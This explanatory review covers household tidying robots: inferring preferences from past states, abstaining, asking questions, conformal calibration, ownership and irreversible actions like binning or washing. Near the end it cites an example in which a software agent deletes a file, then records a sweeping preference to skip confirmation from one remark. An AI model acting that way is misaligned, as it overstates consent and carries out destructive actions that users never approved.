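A robot that waits for people to tidy learns nothing if they never do. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be.

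The inference can also fail in a tidy home if nobody has had a reason to touch the object. Shah and colleagues tested their robot in a room where the vase was far from Alice's usual route. It inferred almost nothing about whether she cared about the vase, and broke it on the way to the door. The robots with a penalty for changes went around it. Shah and colleagues' robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she might have walked into the vase. This is a reason for a home robot to count only the occasions when somebody tidied near the object. If Ana never clears the corner where Ben builds things, the fact that the car is still there is no evidence that she wants it left alone.

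The example also treats the four tidyings as independent tests. If Ana decided once to leave the car until the weekend and kept to that decision, they are closer to one test, and 0.93 is too high.

### How far a robot can rely on the past

Shah and colleagues' method also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting in the room. An intact vase is stronger evidence if she has been there for months than if she arrived a minute ago. When the researchers overestimated the time, the robot still tended to learn what to avoid but became worse at learning what to do. They conclude that performance degrades gracefully, whereas *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes the method as highly sensitive to this estimate. A home robot could guess less by recording when people tidy, though that adds to the records it keeps of what they do.

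The original tests used small grid worlds, and the researchers gave the robot the rules of each world and a list of the features that might matter. Lindner and colleagues replaced the full list of possible histories with learned models that simulate backwards from the present. From as little as one snapshot, their method could imitate skills such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. That is a big advance on grid worlds, but a living room also has other people and many more features that might matter.

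A robot can more safely use evidence from the past to decide what to leave alone than to decide what to do. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, the robot found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples, and started picking more. This was the intended result, but the researchers question whether robots should take on tasks this way, since the robot might do the inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it. If a pile of shirts has stayed on a chair for a month, a robot has some reason not to move it, but that doesn't justify putting more shirts there.

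If the scrap of paper appeared this morning, the robot can't learn anything from the fact that it's still there. Evidence will also become scarcer once the robot tidies every evening, because Ana and Ben will probably tidy less, and more of the objects that stay in place will be ones the robot chose to leave. If it counted its own decisions as evidence, it would become more confident each night without learning anything about what Ana and Ben want.

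### Learning when not to place something

A robot can also learn directly from what a resident leaves out when arranging a room. Collin and Ayub designed APOLLO, which combines a small personal model with a language model, to decide both where objects go and which ones not to place at all, a decision called abstention.

The small model learns from one resident's earlier arrangements of one room. It represents every object and every surface as a list of 32 numbers, and "unplaced" counts as an extra surface. To create training examples, the system takes an arrangement, removes up to six objects and trains the model to predict where they belong. The score for putting an object on a surface is:

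score = (object's numbers) · (surface's numbers) + (surface's bias)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The surface's numbers reflect what is already there and, to a varying degree, the rest of the room. The model converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If Ana never puts souvenirs on display, "unplaced" will end up with a high score for souvenirs, just as a bookshelf does for books.

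APOLLO then calculates the margin, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities. If the small model gives a souvenir a 0.70 chance of being unplaced and a 0.15 chance of belonging on the shelf, the margin is 0.55, and APOLLO accepts the small model's answer. If a notebook has a 0.36 chance of being unplaced and a 0.34 chance of belonging on the desk, the margin is only 0.02, so APOLLO passes the notebook to the language model, which works in the same way as ContextSortLM.

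Collin and Ayub tested APOLLO on APOR, a collection of 900 room arrangements by 30 simulated residents. They set the margin threshold at 0.05, and APOLLO passed 57 percent of the objects to the language model. The table shows accuracy for objects that had a place, objects that should stay unplaced, and both together.

| Method | Placement accuracy (percent) | Abstention accuracy (percent) | Overall (percent) |
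|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Small model alone | 17 | 56 | 38 |
| APOLLO | 25 | 47 | 39 |

APOLLO has the best overall score, but only by a point. Compared with the small model alone, it finds the right place for 8 more of every 100 objects that have one, but wrongly puts away 9 more of every 100 that should stay unplaced. If overstepping is worse than leaving a job undone, the small model alone is the better choice. A designer could try consulting the language model only when neither of the small model's top two answers is "unplaced".

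All these scores are low. On average across the ten types of resident, about 30 percent of the objects the robot had to decide on should have stayed unplaced, so a robot that never placed anything would score roughly 30 percent overall, which is better than ContextSortLM. For the most selective type of resident, who left out 72 percent of objects, the small model scored 77 percent, only slightly more than a robot that did nothing. The small model also matched ContextSortLM on Ramachandruni and Chernova's PARSEC benchmark, but every object there has a place, so that result is not evidence that it has learned when to abstain. APOLLO's abstention accuracy also fell from 51 percent in the simplest third of rooms to 38 percent in the most complex third.

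The language model in these tests was Llama 3.3, and a current model might be better at abstaining.

### Simulated residents

The language model that played APOR's residents varied a lot in how many objects it left unplaced. To make the test more balanced, Collin and Ayub kept a random 40 percent of those objects and removed the rest, which brought the overall share of unplaced objects down to 17 percent. That share is therefore partly a design choice and not an estimate for real homes. In Ana's living room, the robot should leave three of the six objects alone.

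APOR also scores the robot against a fixed arrangement, with nobody there to react. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, found that tests with an unchanging user can make a robot look better than it is. They retested earlier methods for anticipating people's needs, using a simulated person who adapted to the robot's actions, and some of the methods created more work than they saved. Moving the wrong object can create work because somebody has to put it back. If the robot took apart Ben's car, he would lose far more time than the robot saves by picking up a sock.

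### "Unplaced" and "leave it there"

In APOR, an unplaced object is one that the resident doesn't want on any of the furniture in the room. That isn't the same as wanting it left where it is. Ana may not want a souvenir on any shelf in the living room but might be happy for the robot to take it to the attic, while Ben wants his car to stay in a particular spot on the floor. APOR gives both objects the same label and doesn't record where an unplaced object is lying. A robot that has already picked up the souvenir has to put it down somewhere, and the label doesn't specify where.

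The test also doesn't cover whether to move objects that are already on a surface, which the robot uses only as clues. A good score on APOR therefore wouldn't show that a robot would leave Ana's unopened can on the coffee table.

For each object, a tidying robot needs a separate option to leave it where it is, and examples of when to choose that option. It could get some of these examples by watching residents tidy. Each time Ana picks up the clothes around the Lego car but leaves the car on the floor, she gives the robot another example.

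## Choosing whether to act, ask or leave an object alone

A robot can learn about an object from Ana's examples or from what earlier tidying left in place, but this evidence only makes some answers more probable than others. The robot might be 80 percent sure that the white sock goes in the drawer, but find the drawer and the closet almost equally likely for the navy shirt. It then has to decide whether to put each object away, ask somebody about it or leave it where it is.

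### Comparing the costs

One way to choose is to estimate what each option will cost the residents in minutes of their time. Suppose a question takes half a minute to answer, and an object that the robot leaves behind takes somebody a minute to put away. A garment in the wrong place takes two minutes to find, and the Lego car takes an hour to rebuild. The expected loss from acting is:

expected loss = chance of error × cost of the error

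The robot should act, ask or leave the object alone, depending on which would cause the least trouble.

| Object | Best guess | Chance of error | Cost of error (minutes) | Expected loss (minutes) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White sock | Drawer, 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.4 | Put away |
| Navy shirt | Drawer, 0.45 (closet, 0.40) | 0.55 | 2 | 1.1 | Ask |
| Lego car | Take apart and shelve, 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 | 12 | Ask |

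The robot estimates the same chance of error for the car and the sock, but it should ask about the car because a mistake there would be 30 times as bad. It can put clothing away without asking if the chance of error is below 0.5 / 2, or 25 percent. It can take the car apart without asking only if the chance of error is below 0.5 / 60, or about 0.8 percent.

These figures are invented, and a designer could only estimate the real ones. At 80 percent confidence, the robot should ask about anything that would take more than two and a half minutes to put right. If a misplaced sock took three minutes to put right instead of two, the expected loss would be 0.6 minutes, and the robot should ask about the sock too. The decision about the car is much less sensitive to such changes.

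Leaving the car out wastes a minute only if somebody wants it packed away, so the expected loss is one minute times the chance that somebody does. If the robot counted a full minute every time it left the car, as in these figures, asking would always be better than leaving. After the car had been left out through four thorough tidyings, the robot was 93 percent sure that somebody wanted it left alone. Leaving it would then waste 0.07 minutes on average, less time than Ben would lose to a question. The robot should ask only when the chance that somebody wants the car packed away is between 50 percent and about 99.2 percent.

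The time Ana loses to a question also varies. If she is on an important call, an interruption might lose her five minutes. The robot should still put the sock away, but it should leave the shirt, because she would lose one minute that way and 1.1 if the robot guessed.

One answer can also apply to several objects. Suppose the robot is unsure about two white socks for the same reason. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.4 minutes per sock, or 0.8 minutes for the pair, and one half-minute question would settle both. The question is worth asking for the pair but not for either sock alone. A robot that considers each object separately will therefore ask too few questions when it first arrives, which is when the answers are most useful.

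### Checking the robot's confidence

These calculations depend on accurate probabilities. If the robot is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence, the expected loss for the sock is 0.6 minutes, and the robot should have asked. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold for asking by checking the model's confidence against cases with known answers.

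In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. It then presents the options to the model as a multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model gives each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would work badly because they depend heavily on sentence length.

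The designer also needs a set of practice cases, each with a known right answer. A case's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The designer sorts the N scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. For 19 cases and an error rate of 10 percent, this is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18.

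Suppose that score is 0.72. In each new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. These options form a prediction set, a list of plausible answers that should include the right one in a chosen share of cases, here 90 percent. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it; otherwise, it asks.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 practice cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all the scores. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the prediction set has a 90 percent chance of including the right answer.

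This argument holds however poor the language model is. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters, the system still met its target for correct plans. It made up for the weaker model by asking for help more often, in 86 percent of cases compared with 67 percent for their usual model.

### Why confidence is not enough

For the navy shirt, the drawer (0.45) and the closet (0.40) are both above 0.28, so the robot asks. For the sock, only the drawer is above 0.28, so the robot would put it there without asking. For the Lego car, the only option above 0.28 is to take it apart and shelve the bricks, so the robot would do that without asking too.

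The method developed by Ren and colleagues counts all errors equally. They introduce their work with the danger of putting a metal bowl in a microwave, which could start a fire, but their success rates count that mistake the same as putting a toy donut in the wrong place.

A designer could set a lower error rate for more harmful mistakes. For the half-built Lego car, the acceptable rate is 1 in 120, and the formula needs at least 119 practice cases to give a threshold that strict. The designer won't have that many half-built Lego cars, so they would have to include other fragile things and hope that the model's confidence is equally reliable for all of them. It is simpler to use the prediction set to find the plausible answers, and then check how harmful a mistake would be before acting, even if only one answer remains.

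### What the guarantee covers

The 90 percent rate is an average over all cases, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose the robot deals with 100 objects, asks about 60 of them and acts alone on the other 40. If the prediction set leaves out the right answer ten times, all ten could be among the 40. The robot would then be wrong a quarter of the time when it acts alone, even though it has met the 90 percent target.

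A small set of practice cases can also be unrepresentative. With 19 cases, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that the true rate is below 80 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold to give a 99 percent chance of meeting the target. Labelling them took an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps.

Errors also accumulate over a tidying session. If the robot has an independent 90 percent chance of being right about each of six objects, it will get all six right 53 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate whole tasks as well as single decisions. They score each task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right answer at any step.

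In a test of this method, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but it had been told only some of them. The robot succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, against a target of 75 percent, while a version that never asked succeeded in 38 percent. But the robot that could ask needed help with 58 percent of its steps, and at least once in 92 percent of trials.

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot asked for help in 67 percent of trials. It chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time, just above its target, but completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee of meeting the target assumes that the robot can carry out its plans and has an accurate description of the objects around it.

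The guarantee may not hold at all when the robot moves to a new home. Suppose a manufacturer calibrates the robot on a large sample of homes and reaches 90 percent overall. The rate could be 95 percent in four-fifths of those homes and 70 percent in the rest. Ana's home might be like the ones at 70 percent, or unlike any home in the sample.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect practice cases from the person it will work for. Those cases would suit Ana's home better, but she probably won't want to label 400 of them, and the labels will go out of date when she reorganises her closet. The method also relies on her to answer accurately whenever the robot asks for help.

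### Asking who owns something

COIN, Hashimoto and colleagues' system for working out who owns what, applies conformal prediction to people instead of receptacles. A language model scores each resident from 0 to 1 as a possible owner of an object, based on the resident's family role and occupation, who has used the object, and who owns similar or nearby things. COIN keeps everyone who scores above a threshold, which is calibrated with the aim of including the true owner 80 percent of the time. It asks about the objects whose ownership is least certain, and each question names one or two likely owners and may add "someone else".

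The researchers tested COIN in a simulated home with a father, a mother and a son, 34 objects and a week of activity. It identified the exact set of owners for 98.8 percent of the objects, but asked an average of 28.4 questions, close to one per object. Without questions, it was right about 57.4 percent of the objects, so the questions corrected its answers for about 14 objects. Naming each object's most frequent user as its owner was right for 64.7 percent, without any questions.

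That simple method made no mistakes on objects that only their owners used. But when several people used an object about equally often, it was right only 11 percent of the time, while COIN was right every time. A robot could therefore save residents a lot of effort by asking mainly about things that more than one person uses. COIN also asked four or five more questions when either background information or usage records were missing.

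COIN's statistical guarantee is that the prediction set will contain at least one of an object's true owners at the target rate, but not necessarily all of them. Hashimoto and colleagues state that the set will contain all the true owners at that rate, but their calibration score depends only on the true owner with the highest score. If Ana and Ben jointly own a lamp, the set could include Ana and leave out Ben. That may be good enough for deciding whom to ask about moving the lamp, but not for giving it away.

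*Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* (Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes ActOwL, an earlier system that asks fewer questions. A language model first sorts objects into those that people usually share, such as tissue boxes, and those that usually have one owner. ActOwL asks only about the second group. It picks the object with the highest information gain, which is how much it expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about ownership. After each answer, it updates its estimates and picks again.

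One answer can help ActOwL infer who owns several objects because it relies on the assumption that a person's belongings tend to be near each other and look alike. If the red cup in the study is Ben's, the red notebook beside it is more likely to be his too.

In COIN's simulated home, ActOwL asked 19.7 questions and found the right owners for 67.4 percent of objects. It missed nearly half of the true owners overall, possibly because it never asks about an object once the language model has classed it as shared.

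COIN can make lasting mistakes too. In one example, it assigned the son's cup to his mother and still had not corrected this after 20 questions, because its guesses about related objects had reinforced the error. A robot could avoid asking questions by watching how people use things, as Huber and colleagues' COOL does, but this saves residents time at the expense of some privacy.

### Asking questions that separate the possibilities

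A question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what the robot does. If Ana and Ben both keep mugs in the cabinet, the robot can put a mug away without finding out whose it is.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) finds such questions for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot starts with two demonstrations of how a person does it. A language model writes five different preferences that would each explain both demonstrations, and a planner works out where the new groceries would go under each one. The language model then writes two yes-or-no questions for every pair of preferences, 20 in total. APRICOT asks the question with the highest information gain and uses the answer to update the probability of each preference.

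The three rules that fit Ana's four example garments show how this works. Suppose the robot considers them equally likely:

- Dark clothes go in the closet.
- Only dark shirts go in the closet.
- Only purple and black shirts go in the closet.

The robot could ask whether dark socks go in the closet. A yes would leave only the rule about dark clothes, and a no would leave the two rules about shirts. Or it could ask whether navy shirts go in the closet. A yes would leave the rules about dark clothes and dark shirts, and a no would leave only the rule about purple and black shirts. Each question has an information gain of about 0.92 bits, because it separates one rule from the other two.

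But if the robot is holding a navy shirt, the question about shirts is better. Whichever answer Ana gives, the robot will know where to put the shirt, even if it still can't tell which rule she follows. If it asked about socks and Ana said no, it would have to ask again.

APRICOT stops asking questions once it has a plan that is close to the best one under every preference that is still likely. It can therefore leave open where the user wants socks to go when there are no socks to put away.

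In 100 test cases with a language model playing the user, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the true one 58 percent of the time and asked an average of 2.15 questions. TidyBot's method, which summarises examples and asks no questions, was right 35 percent of the time. A language model that managed the whole conversation itself was right 39 percent of the time and asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. Most of the benefit of asking questions therefore seems to come from choosing them well.

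Even with good questions, APRICOT was wrong in 42 percent of cases. It assumes that one of its candidate preferences is equivalent to the true one. If Ana hangs up the shirts she wears to work, all three rules about colour are wrong, and asking her to choose among them can't reveal the real reason. A robot could reduce this risk by occasionally asking why, or by letting her answer "none of these".

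### Asking what the robot may change

APRICOT's questions are about where things go. A robot may also need to ask whether it can change something on the way, for example by opening a door or moving a box. Asking about everything it is unsure of would be safe but "unbearably tedious", according to *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), which presents a method for choosing the questions. The method divides the features of a home into those the robot may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The robot treats the last group as forbidden until somebody gives permission.

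The robot therefore first works out which permissions could change its plan. In one example, it has to turn off a switch on the other side of a building. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot never asks about one other box and one other door, because it wouldn't choose a route involving them however its questions were answered.

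If many questions remain, the robot chooses a few to ask together. For each possible set, it finds the answers that would make the set fall furthest short of the best alternative in time saved. This shortfall is the set's maximum regret. The robot asks the set with the smallest maximum regret, which limits how much more time other questions could have saved.

Suppose Ana's robot has to carry laundry to the washing machine, and it can ask her about two things. It has four routes:

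- Crossing the pale rug and moving a box takes 3 minutes.
- Crossing the rug and going around the box takes 4 minutes.
- Opening the kitchen door takes 5 minutes.
- Going the long way round takes 10 minutes and needs no permission.

| Permissions it asks for | Worst case | Maximum regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Rug and box | Ana would forbid the rug but allow the door, so it takes 10 minutes instead of 5 | 5 |
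| Box and door | Ana would forbid the door but allow the rug and box, so it takes 10 minutes instead of 3 | 7 |
| Rug and door | Ana would allow the rug and box, so it takes 4 minutes instead of 3 | 1 |

Asking Ana about the rug and the door gives the robot a good alternative if she refuses either one. The fastest route needs permission for both the rug and the box, so if she says no to the rug, permission to move the box is useless.

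Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated grid with ten carpets, where the robot could ask one question about several carpets before setting off. The method always found the set of carpets to ask about that gave the smallest maximum regret, and it was faster than checking every combination. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only some of them.

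The method needs no estimate of how likely Ana is to agree, which is useful in an unfamiliar home. However, it gives unlikely answers the same weight as likely ones. If nearly everyone lets robots cross their rugs, a robot with experience of other homes could use that knowledge to choose better questions. The method also assumes that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about another. But if Ana keeps the robot off one pale rug, the robot should expect her to feel the same way about the other.

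Sometimes the robot starts without a plan it knows is safe, for example if every route involves changing something. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up from 2020, extends the approach to this case. The robot tries to minimize the average number of questions it asks before it either finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one. If there isn't one, it should leave the job undone.

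### During the task or afterwards

The timing of a question affects how easily people can answer it. *EgoAsk* reports an experiment from September 2026 in which 18 people put away everyday objects in a laboratory made to look like a home. They wore smart glasses that let the robot see what they saw. Each person tidied three sets of five objects. In one round, they decided what to teach the robot. In another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and in the remaining round it asked them after they had finished.

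During tidying, the robot chose what to ask by giving each gap in its knowledge two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what the person was doing and one for usefulness in later tasks. It multiplied the scores and asked about the gap with the highest product, if it was above zero. For example, if someone was drinking from a cup, the robot might ask what they usually drank from it.

The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more of a burden.

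| Burden | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall what they did with an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload hardly changed, but the sources of effort did. The robot's questions, regardless of when it asked them, saved people from guessing what it needed to know. Asking during tidying also meant they didn't need to remember what they had done, but it may have interrupted them more, though the evidence for this was weak.

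Eleven of the 18 participants most preferred questions while the robot tidied, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. One participant had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. Another wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. A third suggested that the robot ask immediately about things that people put in different places, but wait to ask about things that have a fixed place.

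People also wanted to check what the robot had learned. After one answer, the robot said it had remembered, but the participant couldn't tell what it had remembered.

These results come from a single session with people aged 19 to 33, so they don't show how residents would feel after months of questions. The participants were also tidying by themselves, with the objects in front of them. If the robot is tidying while Ana works in another room, a question about the shirt will interrupt her work, and she may have to come and look.

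In that situation, it may be better for the robot to leave uncertain objects where they are and ask about them together later. Suppose a question takes 0.5 minutes, 0.4 for the interruption and 0.1 for the answer. Five separate questions would take 2.5 minutes, but five together would take 0.9, or 0.18 each. The robot should then ask about the sock as well, since 0.18 minutes is less than the expected loss of 0.4 minutes from guessing. Photographs would help Ana remember the objects, so she would lose less by answering later.

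### The burden of questions and the harm of silence

Question rates that seem acceptable in an experiment would be exhausting in a whole home. At COIN's rate, a robot would ask almost 1,900 questions about the 2,260 objects that Arnold and colleagues counted in three rooms. Answering them would take nearly 16 hours at half a minute each. A robot has to learn far more from each answer, for example by asking about rules that cover many objects and remembering the answers.

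Asking too few questions can also waste a lot of time if the robot acts anyway. If it breaks the Lego car because it didn't ask, Ben loses as much time as he would spend answering 120 questions. If it leaves the car alone without asking, someone spends at most a minute tidying.

If Ana will answer only one question today, the robot should ask about the shirt and leave the car alone, even though a mistake with the car would be far worse. The robot is 80 percent sure that somebody wants the car packed away, so the expected loss from leaving it is 0.8 minutes. A question takes half a minute, so asking about the car would save 0.3 minutes. Without a question, the best option for the shirt is to leave it, with a loss of one minute, so asking would save 0.5 minutes.

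Asking too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. Suppose Ana is tired of them and answers wrongly 10 percent of the time. There is a 0.2 chance that the car should stay and, if it should, a 0.1 chance that she tells the robot to take it apart. If the robot does what she says, these mistakes add 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.2 minutes to the expected time lost by asking, which makes leaving the car the better option. Before acting on permission to move or take apart anything fragile or hard to replace, the robot should confirm it, preferably with the owner, because a hurried yes from Ana doesn't mean that Ben agrees.

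People will sometimes ignore a question. If the robot took silence as permission, it would be most likely to act on its own when the residents were busy or away, and so least able to stop it. If Ben doesn't reply, the robot should leave his car on the floor and ask again when he is free.

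## Throwing things away

If the robot takes Ben's Lego car apart, he will notice as soon as he sees the bricks, and he can rebuild it. If it throws out the scrap of paper on the coffee table, Ana may not miss the number written on it until she needs it next month, when the paper will be gone. She may never find out that the robot took it. A misplaced shirt is still in the home, where somebody will eventually find it.

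Late discovery also makes it hard for the robot to learn what to throw away, because people can't object to a loss until they notice it. The robot could throw out something valuable every month and still receive no complaints.

### Rubbish that somebody wanted

People make this mistake too. In 2024 a lift technician at the LAM museum in the Netherlands threw away two dented beer cans that were a work by the French artist Alexandre Lavet, who had painted every detail by hand (LAM museum, 2024). The museum had displayed the cans in its glass lift shaft as though builders had left them there, and the technician was a stand-in, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). ArtReview reports that a curator noticed they were missing and recovered them from the bin just before they went to the main refuse site.

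The technician made a reasonable guess, since nearly every dented can in a lift shaft is rubbish. The work survived because somebody who knew it should be there noticed it was missing in time. Ana's robot, with general permission to recycle empty cans, could easily make the same mistake.

*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) points out that what counts as rubbish depends on the owner's point of view, and that a robot can't tell just by watching. The robot in the study collects rubbish from people by showing them that it is available and interpreting how they respond. A home robot could similarly bring Ana the bin and let her drop the paper in herself.

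How often people use a thing is also a poor guide to its value. *That Is What We Have Left of Her* describes how Norwegian parents felt about keepsakes of infants who had died. The parents often looked at blankets and memory books, but clothes the child had never worn could be too painful to face. A robot that judged value by use would choose unworn baby clothes at the back of a closet for donation. More generally, *Can Occupational Therapy Address the Occupational Implications of Hoarding?* cites research linking meaningful possessions in the home to people's sense of identity and their wellbeing.

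### Losing things without agreeing to it

The harm can go well beyond the value of the objects. Parker, Waddington and Gregory (2026), in *Exploring experiences of forced clearances in people with hoarding difficulties*, interviewed nine people with hoarding disorder whose belongings others had cleared out against their will. Four of the clearances were by relatives, and the rest involved councils, housing associations or a repossession. On a questionnaire about the event, seven people scored above the level that suggests post-traumatic stress disorder. Two of those seven were describing clearances by relatives more than 30 years earlier.

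One participant, who said of the loss, "I've lost part of myself", stopped trusting their parents and began to hoard more. Another scored zero on the questionnaire and accepted that the relative had meant well, but had still driven around searching bins for the missing things.

These people had lost many possessions at once, and the researchers recruited mostly through support groups, so the study doesn't show how Ana would feel about losing one piece of paper. But Parker and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.5 percent of people have hoarding disorder. A robot that sells widely will end up in some of their homes, so it needs a setting that stops it from throwing anything away.

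A robot also saves a resident little time if they no longer trust it and have to search the bins after every tidying session. *Hoarding Disorder and Diogenes Syndrome* describes a woman who began checking every rubbish bag after she lost several valuable items while moving house. Her case is extreme, because she had a long history of severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### The put-aside box

The robot can place the paper in a put-aside box instead of binning it or interrupting Ana. A resident looks through the apparent rubbish in this box before anyone throws it out.

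Suppose the robot is 97 percent sure that the paper is rubbish. If it is wrong, Ana has to spend 300 minutes searching old messages and ringing people to replace the number. Looking at one item in the box takes her 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, and rescuing something takes another 3 minutes. The same comparison as for the sock and the shirt gives these results.

| Option | Calculation | Expected loss (minutes) |
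|---|---|---|
| Bin the paper | 0.03 × 300 | 9 |
| Ask Ana now | One question | 0.5 |
| Put it in the box | 0.1 + 0.03 × 3 | 0.19 |

The box is the best option by a wide margin. To find out when binning would be better, let p be the chance that somebody wants the object. Binning beats the box when:

300p < 0.1 + 3p

297p < 0.1

p < 0.00034, or about 1 in 3,000

A robot that is 97 percent sure an object is trash is not nearly sure enough to throw it away. If it found ten such objects a day and binned them all, it would throw out about 110 wanted things a year. If it were wrong only 1 time in 3,000, it would throw out about one a year. Ana would spend about six hours replacing it, about as long as she would spend that year looking through the box.

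The threshold depends on how much could be lost. If an item takes only ten minutes to replace, binning it is better when the chance that this is a mistake is below about 1 in 70. A keepsake from somebody who has died can't be replaced, so the robot shouldn't bin it at any level of confidence.

If the chance that somebody wants an object is above about 13 percent, the robot should ask Ana straight away instead of putting it in the box, because she would otherwise spend too much time rescuing things.

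A robot can't get a reliable figure like 1 in 3,000 by asking a language model how confident it is, and checking the figure would take thousands of trials. It is more practical for residents to list the few kinds of things that may go straight into the bin, such as vegetable peelings and used tissues. Everything else would go in the box, unless an ownership norm or another restriction forbids the robot from touching it.

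### What the box doesn't solve

Food waste needs a separate rule because peelings would rot in the box and a wet teabag could ruin the paper underneath. The robot can bin obvious scraps if it has permission, but it could put half a birthday cake in the fridge until somebody decides whether to keep it.

Hazards such as broken glass, leaking batteries and loose tablets are harder to handle. It isn't safe to leave them on the floor or put them in a box that people search by hand and children may be able to reach. The robot should tell someone immediately and, if it can do so safely, keep people away until that person arrives.

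The calculation also assumes that Ana looks carefully. If she overlooks one wanted item in ten, the expected loss for the paper rises from 0.19 to about 1.1 minutes, which is more than the loss from asking her. Ana might pay more attention to an object when asked about it alone than when it is in a full box.

Residents may eventually stop looking and tip the whole box into the bin. Even then, the delay helps. Suppose Ana never looks through the box, but the robot keeps its contents for a month, and she would miss 80 percent of the things she wants within that time. The expected loss for the paper is:

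0.03 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 300) ≈ 1.9 minutes

That is much better than 9, but still worse than asking. The robot also shouldn't treat an emptied box as proof that everything in it was rubbish.

A resident who is tired of being asked may tell the robot to stop asking. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who told a software agent to delete a to-do file. When the agent asked if they were sure, the user replied, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent deleted the file and saved a note that the user "prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts", turning a remark about one minor file into a general preference. If Ana says the same about a crisp packet, the robot should remember only that it may throw out crisp packets without asking.

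### Washing, dismantling and shredding

Other chores can destroy things just as completely. Researchers working on software agents have begun to sort actions by how fully they can be undone, and their categories also apply to household chores. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing harmful actions by such agents, uses five categories. The household examples here are not from that paper.

| Kind of action | Household example | Getting it back |
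|---|---|---|
| Has an exact inverse | Moving a sealed can to the fridge | Move it back |
| Reversible within a limit | Putting paper in the recycling bin | Only before collection |
| Compensable, with some loss | Taking the Lego car apart | Rebuild it in an hour |
| Irreversibly consumes something | Shredding paper, or shrinking a wool jumper in a hot wash | Impossible |
| Has effects outside the system | Giving a shirt to a charity shop | Depends on other people |

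POLAR scores each action on how reversible it is, and actions in the last two categories always score zero. An action in the second category counts as reversible only while the limit still holds. So the day after a collection, the recycling bin is a fairly safe place for an object the robot is unsure about, but an hour before the next collection it isn't.

The system also adds up losses over a sequence of actions. Suppose Ana's scrap of paper is in a pocket of Ben's jeans, and the robot picks up the jeans, puts them in the washing machine and starts a wash. It can undo the first two steps but not the wash, so it should check the pockets and the care label before it starts the machine, even if it was confident when it picked up the jeans.

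An action that is harmless to one object can ruin another. Washing is fine for a towel, for example, but can ruin a wool jumper. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies its own five-level scheme to 536 software tools and takes account of what each tool is acting on. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that stops hard-to-undo actions until someone approves them. The guard stopped the action in all 29 recorded runs where they could link an attack on an agent to a particular action. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool only reads information or also changes it, stopped the action in 18 of them. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 ordinary runs.

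A home robot would probably need to ask more often, since laundry and rubbish are everyday jobs. But Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand, and a robot can easily take photographs as it works. Photographs of each stage would make the Lego car easier to rebuild. A photograph of the scrap of paper would save the number, but it would be little comfort if the paper were a letter from Ana's grandmother. The robot would also need Ana's permission to keep images of private writing.

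### What tests show about models and rubbish

Few tests require a robot to decide whether anyone wants an object. The waste task in *RobotAgentBench* gives the robot rules for what is recyclable, and the robot has to touch the one object that fits them. *E0.5* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, includes a test in which the robot is told to put the trash in the bin. The researchers decide beforehand which objects are trash, including crumpled paper. The score is the share of those objects that reach the bin, so it would not drop if the robot also threw out something else.

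When a model does have to decide, its reasoning can be weak. In a sample answer from *Robot-R1* (2025), a model shown a table with crumpled paper and what may be two apples concludes that the paper is the rubbish because it isn't food, which is reasoning that would also class Ana's phone number as rubbish.

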